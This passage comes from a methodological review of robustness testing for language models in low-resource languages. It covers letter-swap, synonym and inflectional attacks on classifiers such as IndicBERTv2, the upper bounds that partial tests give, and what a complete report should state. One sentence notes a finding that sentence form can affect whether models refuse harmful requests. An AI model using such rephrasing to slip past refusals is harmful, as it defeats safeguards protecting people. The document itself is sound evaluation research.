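For step 3, the researchers used UniMorph and a second inflection table, which they made by collecting every word form in the treebanks with its lemma and features. This gave them 4.2 million entries in 142 languages, 61 of which are not in UniMorph. The method is useful for any language that has a treebank but no inflection table, although it finds only the forms that occur in the treebank.

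A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from 2025, passed 98.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 78.3% in low-resource ones. In 14 of the 101 languages, a small model trained on that language alone did significantly better than all the large models.

These results say which endings a model has learned, but they do not measure robustness. Let $s^+$ be the grammatical sentence, $s^-$ the ungrammatical one, $y$ the correct answer to some task, and $f$ the model's answer. A minimal-pair test and an attack count different things:

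$$\text{passes the pair: } P(s^+) > P(s^-) \qquad\qquad \text{attack succeeds: } f(s^+) = y \text{ and } f(s^-) \neq y$$

The first condition does not involve a task. A model can prefer *The waiters were rude* to *The waiters was rude* and still mislabel the second as a positive review, while another model may have no preference and label both correctly.

Robustness can even rise when accuracy on minimal pairs falls. The version of BERT with a single inflection symbol, described earlier, was more robust to MORPHEUS, but it could not tell *was* from *were*, so it could not have done better than chance on a minimal pair with these two words.

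The pairs also cover only agreement between subjects and verbs, which is particularly common in Indo-European languages. They contain no changes of tense, noun case or word order. Scoring them requires the probability of a whole sentence, which a tester cannot get from a model's answers alone.

The treebank sentences would be a good basis for a real attack. A tester could take a few hundred, have speakers write a question about each, and apply the inflectional or structural edits to the checked trees. Even the 73 Assamese sentences would be enough for a small pilot.

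### Writing templates by hand

Templates produce sentences whose grammar and correct answer are known in advance. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) includes templates for 12 languages, including Finnish, Arabic and Swahili. One Italian template produces a story in which a book and some pens are next to a table and Leonardo puts the pens on the floor. The question is where the book is. The program fills in other objects, places and names, and the template states which words must agree. In French, for example, the adjective takes its gender from the name, giving *Julien est grand* but *Juliette est grande* ("is tall").

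Hlavnova and Ruder connected their program to the same inflector that Jayanthi and Pratapa used, but they listed all the word forms by hand for their own experiments because the inflector makes mistakes. This takes relatively little work because the number of sentences grows much faster than the number of words. A template with 10 names, 15 objects and 12 places has only 37 words to inflect but produces $10 \times 15 \times 12 = 1{,}800$ sentences.

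Some of the tests covered features that English lacks. Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise and sunset, so 11:30 in the morning is called 5:30. Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, got 69% of the Swahili time questions right, while the largest version of its predecessor got 14%. Current models would probably do much better on all of these tests.

Unlike minimal pairs, templates test whether a model gives the right answer. But they don't compare a sentence with an edited version of itself, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with grammar. When a model fails to subtract two strawberries from three in Russian, the arithmetic could be the problem. Generating many sentences from one template can also make results look more precise than they are. PaLM 2 scored 100% on ordinary comparisons in Finnish and 0% on conditional ones, which suggests that a single construction determined the result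 for every sentence.

A tester could turn templates into an attack by writing a second version of each one that keeps the same answer, such as a passive version or one with a wrong verb ending. The tester then counts the questions that the model answers correctly only in the first version. This requires a speaker of the language but no software beyond a program that fills in the blanks. It can test any inflection or structure the speaker thinks of, but it misses failures that arise only in long or complicated real sentences.

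Small hand-made resources of this kind are starting to appear. *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026) presents a manually annotated test of linguistic skills for Tigrinya, a Semitic language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.

### Asking a language model to write the edits

In English, testers already have language models do much of the inflecting, as Kostić and colleagues did with Llama. Whether this works elsewhere depends on how well the models inflect other languages. Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *YallaMorph*, tested this in Arabic with more than 660,000 requests, each giving a lemma and the features of the form they wanted. The best model was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer ones. Its accuracy depended on how common the form was:

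| Occurrences of the form in a large text collection | Correct, with vowel marks | Correct, without vowel marks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 81.3% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 73.8% | 86.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| None | 52.3% | 71.1% |
| The form does not exist | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All requests | 51.9% | 67.0% |

The right-hand column matters more for most attacks because everyday Arabic text leaves out most vowel marks. The overall figure of 67.0% is too pessimistic for ordinary sentences, since about 60% of the requests were for forms that never occurred in the text collection. The bottom rows are more worrying because GPT-5.4 nearly always invented a form when Reda and colleagues asked for one that doesn't exist, such as the feminine of a noun that has none. An attack that tries every slot of a paradigm would make many such requests.

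Arabic has far more text than most languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) had models inflect invented words. If the finding in its title holds, models will inflect worst in the small languages that have no other tools.

Reda and colleagues could mark the answers only because Arabic has CamelMorph, a program that analyses and generates word forms. Testers who lack such a program have no easy way to find out how many of GPT-5.4's edits are wrong, and if they had one, they wouldn't need GPT-5.4 to write the edits.

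Buzaaba and colleagues tested how well large language models and trained parsers parse the nine African languages, and found clear limitations throughout. The models were better at finding a word's head than at naming the relation between the two, but the program in the passive example needs both.

### Testing a model with edits it can write

Suppose a tester has a model write 100 edits and then tests the same model on them. It writes 70 correctly, and a speaker throws out the other 30. Suppose also that the model would misunderstand 20 of the 100 edits if someone else had written them correctly. The result depends on which 20 these are:

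- If they are spread evenly, about 14 of them are among the 70 that remain, and the measured failure rate is 14/70, or 20%, which is correct.
- If all 20 are among the 30 that the model could not write, none remain, and the measured failure rate is zero.

In the second case, the test has removed exactly the forms the model doesn't recognize, so the model looks perfectly robust. Without the speaker, the test can instead make the model look less robust than it is, because the 30 bad edits stay in and each one that causes the model to fail counts as a successful attack. A tester who looks only at the final score can't tell which of these errors has occurred.

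Producing a form and understanding it are different skills, and a model can write a passive correctly on request but misread one in a long exam question. Edits written by a model can therefore still reveal errors, and Llama's English edits lowered the scores of most of the models that Kostić and colleagues tested. Having one model write the edits for another helps if they have different weaknesses. But models learn from much of the same text, so forms too rare for one to learn are likely to be too rare for the other.

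A better option is to give the model that writes the edits information it did not learn in training. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) put grammar rules into the prompts for Tulu, a language of southern India with very little text online. Human raters judged 78% to 85% of the output grammatical. When the researchers supplied incorrect rules instead, the result fell by 47 percentage points, which shows that the models were using the rules. Accuracy would probably be lower for edits, because an edit requires one particular form, while in the conversations tested here a model could avoid forms it might get wrong. The researchers also say that native speakers must check all output.

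A second model can't yet replace those speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared the ratings of model judges with those of native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar. For whether the text was proper Bashkir, it was only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. On the second question, the judges ranked a version of GPT-2 above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while the speakers ranked it below. Judges like these might catch some wrong endings, but a tester who relied on them would accept many sentences that Bashkir speakers wouldn't write.

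Before using a model to write the edits, a tester can at least measure how well it inflects words. A treebank lists word forms with their lemmas and features, so the tester can hide the forms, ask the model to produce them, and count how many it gets right. The table behind *MultiBLiMP 1.0* makes this possible in 142 languages. The score will be somewhat too high, because treebanks contain mostly common forms and the model may have seen the treebank in training. But if a model gets only half of these forms right, the tester knows not to let it write the edits alone.

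## What an evaluation without these edits can claim

A tester without a parser or an inflector can still change letters. Ghosh and colleagues did this in twelve Indian languages, so their results show how much an evaluation can establish when it leaves out inflection and sentence structure.

### The study of twelve Indian languages

Ghosh and colleagues attacked IndicBERTv2, MuRIL, XLM-R and mBERT, which are very small by current standards, with 110 to 278 million parameters. The tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative, detect whether two sentences are paraphrases, and determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

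The attack ranks words by importance as TextFooler does, but hides each word instead of deleting it. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements that differ from the original by one letter. If a replacement changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word. There are three main sources of replacements:

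- Phonetic edits swap letters that sound similar, such as a short vowel and its long counterpart, or two consonants made at the same place in the mouth.
- Look-alike edits swap letters that look similar, or reverse the letters in a consonant cluster.
- Random edits swap a vowel for any other vowel, or a consonant for any other consonant.

The Hindi letters for *b* and *v* look alike, so the attack could change *bekaar* ("useless") to *vekaar* in a review that called a book the worst ever. The model classified the review as negative with 99% confidence before the edit and as positive with 88% confidence after it.

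The table shows accuracy on reviews, averaged over the languages. (The mBERT figures leave out Odia, because its tokeniser cannot read the script.)

| Model | Original text | Phonetic edits | Look-alike edits | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7% | 27.6% | 46.2% | 19.4% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| XLM-R base | 81.4% | 23.7% | 37.3% | 17.6% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 15.0% | 20.8% | 8.2% |
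| XLM-R large | 90.8% | 29.3% | 47.7% | 18.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, but an attack can push accuracy well below that because it keeps searching until it finds a wrong answer.

The inference task gave similar results. When the attack edited the first sentence of each pair, IndicBERTv2's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 26.8% with phonetic edits, 32.0% with look-alike edits and 21.4% with random ones. The paraphrase results are less useful. IndicBERTv2 got only 56.5% right before any edits, and 49.8% in Hindi and Bengali, so the attack mostly changed answers that were right by chance.

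To check the edits, three native speakers each of Hindi and Bengali judged reviews based on 50 test sentences per language:

| Language and edit | Right label, before and after | Grammar rating, before and after | Similarity in meaning (up to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, phonetic | 94% → 90% | 4.6 → 4.3 | 0.89 |
| Hindi, look-alike | 98% → 86% | 4.6 → 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Hindi, random | 94% → 86% | 4.6 → 3.4 | 0.79 |
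| Bengali, phonetic | 91% → 82% | 4.2 → 3.9 | 0.86 |
| Bengali, look-alike | 94% → 80% | 4.2 → 3.7 | 0.85 |
| Bengali, random | 98% → 68% | 4.3 → 3.4 | 0.80 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that phonetic and look-alike edits are harder for people to notice than random ones. The grammar and similarity ratings support this for look-alike edits. The phonetic ratings cannot be compared with the others, because the raters listened to recordings of the phonetic edits but read the rest. A long vowel in place of a short one may be easier to miss in speech than in writing, and the model received only the written version.

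Ghosh and colleagues lacked the resources to evaluate their inflectional attack and had no dependency parsers good enough for structural edits. Both limitations appear in the December 2024 preprint and in the April 2025 published version, which added the larger XLM-R model.

Two later studies of Indian languages don't fill the gap. The edits in *IndicSentEval* (2025) include dropping a sentence's verbs or keeping only its nouns, which removes much of the meaning. *IndicDetect* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil with seven kinds of edit, including paraphrases, misspellings and synonyms, but none that targets inflection.

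### Why a partial test gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under the worst edit in a stated set. Let $A(x)$ be the set of versions of a sentence $x$ that the tester allows, including $x$ itself. For $n$ sentences with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the robust accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

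The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one wrong answer to any version of a sentence makes the whole sentence count as 0.

Suppose the tester adds inflectional edits to $A$, giving a larger set $B$. A sentence that counted as 0 stays at 0, because the edit that broke it is still in the set, and a sentence that counted as 1 may fall to 0. So $R(B)$ cannot be higher than $R(A)$.

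For example, suppose a model gets all of 100 sentences right. It still gets 40 right under the worst spelling edits, and 70 under the worst inflectional edits. If the tester allows either kind of edit (but not both in one sentence), the result depends on which 30 sentences the inflectional edits break:

- If spelling edits had already broken all 30, robust accuracy stays at 40%.
- If all 30 are among the 40 that survived the spelling edits, it falls to 10%.

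A tester who has run only the spelling edits knows that the answer is at most 40%, but not how far below 40% it is.

Searching one word at a time loosens the bound further, because the search can miss an edit that would have broken the model. If every edit is valid, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} \ \ge \ R(\text{edits tried}) \ \ge \ R(\text{all valid edits})$$

If an edit changes the right answer, the tester counts a correct response as a failure, and measured accuracy can fall below the true figure.

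The Tamil results show that testing only some of the edits can mislead. IndicBERTv2 got 94.8% of the Tamil reviews right before the attack and 92.2% when the attack could swap only similar-sounding consonants. A tester who tried only those swaps would have called the model nearly immune. But accuracy fell to 34.6% with vowel swaps alone and 33.4% with all the phonetic edits. Tamil has fewer consonants than the other languages, so the consonant attack had few swaps available.

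One Tamil result seems to break the rule. Swapping only voiced and voiceless consonants (such as *b* and *p*) left accuracy at 85.9%, while the full consonant attack, which was supposed to include those swaps, left it at 92.2%. The search over the full set may have missed edits that it found with the smaller set. But the full attack also changed fewer words (2.4% against 5.8%), so its list may not have contained all the voicing swaps.

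### Why random edits did the most damage

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the greater damage from random edits to the larger number of candidates. In Hindi, each word had on average 3.8 random candidates, 2.7 phonetic ones and 1.1 look-alike ones, and accuracy under attack was 19.8%, 29.0% and 34.3% respectively.

This explanation is plausible, but the upper-bound argument does not prove it, because that argument holds only when one set of candidate swaps contains the other. The average Hindi word had 4.2 letters and only 3.8 random candidates, so although a random swap can also be phonetic, the random set must have left out many of the phonetic swaps. The human ratings suggest a second explanation, that a random letter makes a word harder to recognise. Bengali readers mislabelled far more reviews after random edits than after the other two kinds.

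The effect of the number of candidates is easier to see in an additional experiment with synonyms from IndoWordNet, a wordnet for Indian languages. These are the results for IndicBERTv2 on reviews in five of the twelve languages:

| Language | Synonyms per word | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10.8 | 95.7% | 16.0% |
| Gujarati | 6.0 | 94.3% | 26.9% |
| Bengali | 2.1 | 95.5% | 51.3% |
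| Telugu | 1.6 | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| Tamil | 1.1 | 94.8% | 79.1% |

Across all twelve languages, the rank correlation between synonyms per word and accuracy after the attack is about −0.84. Hindi reviews are also longer than Tamil ones (30 words against 21), which gives the attack more words to change, but the number of synonyms probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

This casts doubt on Ghosh and colleagues' finding that the Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) were the most robust. They suggest that changing one letter matters less in these languages because their words are long. That makes sense for letter edits, but it cannot explain why these languages also did best against synonyms, which replace the whole word. Three of the four had the fewest synonyms to try, the same problem as with the inflection tables in the eleven-language MORPHEUS study. The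 finding that Sino-Tibetan languages are the least robust is also weak, because it rests on only one language, Bodo.

### The case that the gap matters little

IndicBERTv2 got only 27.6% of the reviews right under phonetic edits. Adding inflectional edits could lower this figure but not raise it, so the phonetic result is already enough reason not to rely on the model.

This argument assumes that most of the damaging edits were valid. The look-alike edits provide the best check, because the raters read them as text. These edits lowered the model's accuracy by 61 points in Hindi and 52 in Bengali, and the raters' accuracy by 12 and 14. Even if the model failed on every review that the edits made raters mislabel, it still lost 49 points in Hindi and 38 in Bengali on edits that did not mislead them. These figures are rough, because each language had 50 sentences, but the model was clearly fragile.

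The argument also works only for a model that fails. Some newer models lose little accuracy when text contains typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) put random typos into 500 requests to a digital assistant, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points of accuracy. That test did not search for the worst typo, so the model might do much worse under attack. Suppose another model gets 95% right on clean text and 92% under a thorough search for damaging spelling edits. If the search also included inflectional edits, its robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 92%. As models get better at handling typos, we learn less about their overall robustness from a test that contains only typos.

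### The case that the gap matters

One reason to test inflectional edits is that they usually produce real words. A spell-checker run on incoming text could correct *vekaar* to *bekaar*, but it would accept *ignores* in place of *ignored*. So a model behind a spell-checker could be safe from the published letter attacks and still be vulnerable to inflectional edits.

This argument is mostly right for languages that have a good spell-checker, but the two kinds of edit overlap. Some letter edits also produce real words, as when a longer vowel turns the Hindi word *din* ("day") into *dīn* ("poor"), and a weak inflector can produce words that don't exist, such as the Estonian *laptegs*. In languages with large paradigms, a spell-checker also needs a very large list of word forms. Without one, it will flag correct words and be less useful than the argument implies.

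Another reason is that inflectional edits resemble the writing of dialect speakers and, in part, that of learners. MORPHEUS picks the most damaging errors, whereas real learners' inflection errors did little damage when Jayanthi and Pratapa tested them on translation systems.

For dialects, there is some direct evidence. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, imitated related languages by changing the sounds, endings or words of a standard one. They did this in Hindi and six other languages. Changing the endings takes neither an analyser nor an inflector:

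1. Collect the most common endings of content words (150 of them in Hindi).
2. Select each ending for change with a fixed probability.
3. Replace each selected ending with a similar-sounding one.
4. Make the same replacement everywhere in the text.

They tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing it lost. For a score of $b$ on the original text, $s$ on the changed text and $r$ from guessing, the loss is

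$$\frac{b - s}{b - r}$$

On a task with three possible answers, guessing gives 33.3%. A fall from 53.3% to 43.3% is therefore a loss of one half.

Average losses grew roughly in proportion to the amount of change. Translation into English showed the same trends for real relatives of six of the languages (all except English), including Bhojpuri and Maithili for Hindi. When word endings in one Hindi sentence were changed, its translation went from staying up all night at Easter to celebrating Easter "with a full moon".

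The method could be useful for Indian languages that have no inflector, but its edits are not inflectional in the sense used here, because it invents endings instead of choosing a wrong form from the paradigm. In the Easter sentence, *pūrī* ("whole") became *pūrā*, which happens to be the masculine form, but most of the new words are not standard Hindi. A spell-checker would flag many of them, as it would flag many real dialect forms. So the edits that best imitate a dialect are often not the ones that best evade a spell-checker, and a tester may need both kinds.

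Third, the missing edits could change which model or language looks most robust. Rankings already change between types of letter edit. On the inference task, MuRIL did better than IndicBERTv2 under phonetic edits (29.6% against 26.8%) but worse under random ones (18.8% against 21.4%). These gaps are small, but the differences between languages are larger. For IndicBERTv2 on reviews, Hindi had the fifth-highest accuracy of the twelve languages under phonetic edits and the second-lowest under look-alike edits. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.48. Part of this difference comes from how many candidates each language had, so it reflects the tests as well as the model.

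Results from the letter edits alone are therefore enough to reject IndicBERTv2 for a use where people may try to fool it, but not to approve a model, rank models with similar scores, or conclude that a model handles Tamil better than Hindi.

### Whether robustness to one edit predicts another

A tester could ignore the missing edits if models that handle spelling errors also handled wrong endings. Srivastava and Chiang (2026) studied a related question in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, extra training on text with random letter changes, then tested it on German, Italian and Arabic dialects it had not specifically trained on.

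They report that training on letter changes gave the best dialect results in six of nine tasks. To see what the letter changes themselves contributed, it helps to compare this version with one that got the same amount of extra training on clean text. The table averages the dialect scores over three tasks per language:

| Language | Main differences in the dialects tested | No extra training | Clean text | Letter changes |
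|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Spelling | 39.5 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Italian | Vocabulary and spelling | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Arabic | Vocabulary, word forms and spelling | 59.6 | 63.3 | 63.2 |

Letter changes clearly helped in German, where the dialects differ mostly in spelling, but in Arabic they added no benefit on average beyond that of clean text. We would expect this if training on misspellings does not teach a model to handle unfamiliar word forms.

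Another possible explanation is tokenisation. The tokeniser cuts German words into fairly long pieces, which dialect spellings break up. It already cuts Arabic into pieces of about one letter, so dialect spellings change little and there is less for the training to fix. Srivastava and Chiang favour this explanation but point out that it does not explain everything, since tokenisation changed more in the Italian dialects than in the German ones.

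They chose sound changes over changes to words or endings because sound changes need no language-specific models, though training on changed word endings would have been a more direct comparison. They also measured whether training on one kind of change helps with another, while a tester wants to know whether a good score on one predicts a good score on the other.

Most of the evidence on that second question is discouraging. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested 41 models on typos, missing punctuation, lower-case text and swapped neighbouring words. Only typos separated the models widely. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points when typos were added, about 20 times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A tester who had only swapped words would have missed this difference. Accuracy on clean text did not predict the loss from typos either, since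 Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean score but lost 11.7 points.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect on its reliability, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. Some synonyms changed an answer's meaning, so a different grade was sometimes correct. *LANTERN* (2026) found differences even between kinds of spelling error. Accuracy on MMLU fell as typos increased, but doubling letters made no significant difference on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

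One detector's results on Hindi text in *IndicDetect* depended heavily on the choice of measure. Its F1 score (which here combines how many AI-written texts it catches with how often it is right when it labels a text AI-written) stayed above 80 under four of the seven edits but fell to about 20 under the other three. A second measure, which tracks how well the detector ranks AI-written texts above human ones, stayed above 97 out of 100 under all seven. The detector could still tell the texts apart, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. In Telugu, its F1 score never fell below 86 under the same edits.

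None of these studies compares spelling edits with valid inflectional edits on the same models, so the correlation between their effects is unknown. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that sentence form can also affect whether models refuse harmful requests.

### What a complete report would state

A robustness score is much easier to interpret if the tester also reports which edits the tools could make, how good the tools were and who checked the results. For the Indian-language study, such a report would look like this:

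| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit types tried | Phonetic, look-alike and random letter swaps; synonyms, for IndicBERTv2 only |
| Search | One word at a time, most important first; letter edits change one letter per word |
| Tools and their accuracy | Letter tables designed with or reviewed by linguists, and IndoWordNet for synonyms; no accuracy figures |
| Edit coverage | No share of sentences given; on reviews, 2.7 to 4.2 phonetic candidates per word, 0.9 to 1.7 look-alike and 1.1 to 10.8 synonyms, depending on the language |
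| Edits checked by speakers | A sample based on 50 reviews per language, in two of twelve languages, for one model and one of three tasks |
| Types not tested | Inflection, for lack of linguistic resources; sentence structure, for lack of good parsers |

Coverage, the share of sentences with at least one candidate edit, is the most important entry to fill in. For letter edits it is probably close to 100%, because most words contain a letter that can be swapped. For synonyms it could be much lower in Tamil than in Hindi, and without that figure a reader can't tell whether a model did well because it is robust or because the dictionary offered few substitutes. For inflectional and structural edits it is zero, so the study provides no evidence about whether models are robust to them.

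The tester should also publish the result for each sentence, not just the averages. IndicBERTv2 got 27.6% of reviews right under phonetic edits and 46.2% under look-alike edits. From these averages alone, the share it got right in both tests could be anywhere from 0% to 27.6%. Results for each review would give the exact share. They would also let a later team with a working Tamil or Hindi inflector run only the missing edits on the same reviews and add its results to the existing ones.

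With these details, the study supports the claim that changing single letters makes IndicBERTv2 misjudge many Hindi and Bengali reviews that native speakers still understand. Accuracy drops by similar amounts in the other ten languages, but nobody has checked how many of those edits were valid.
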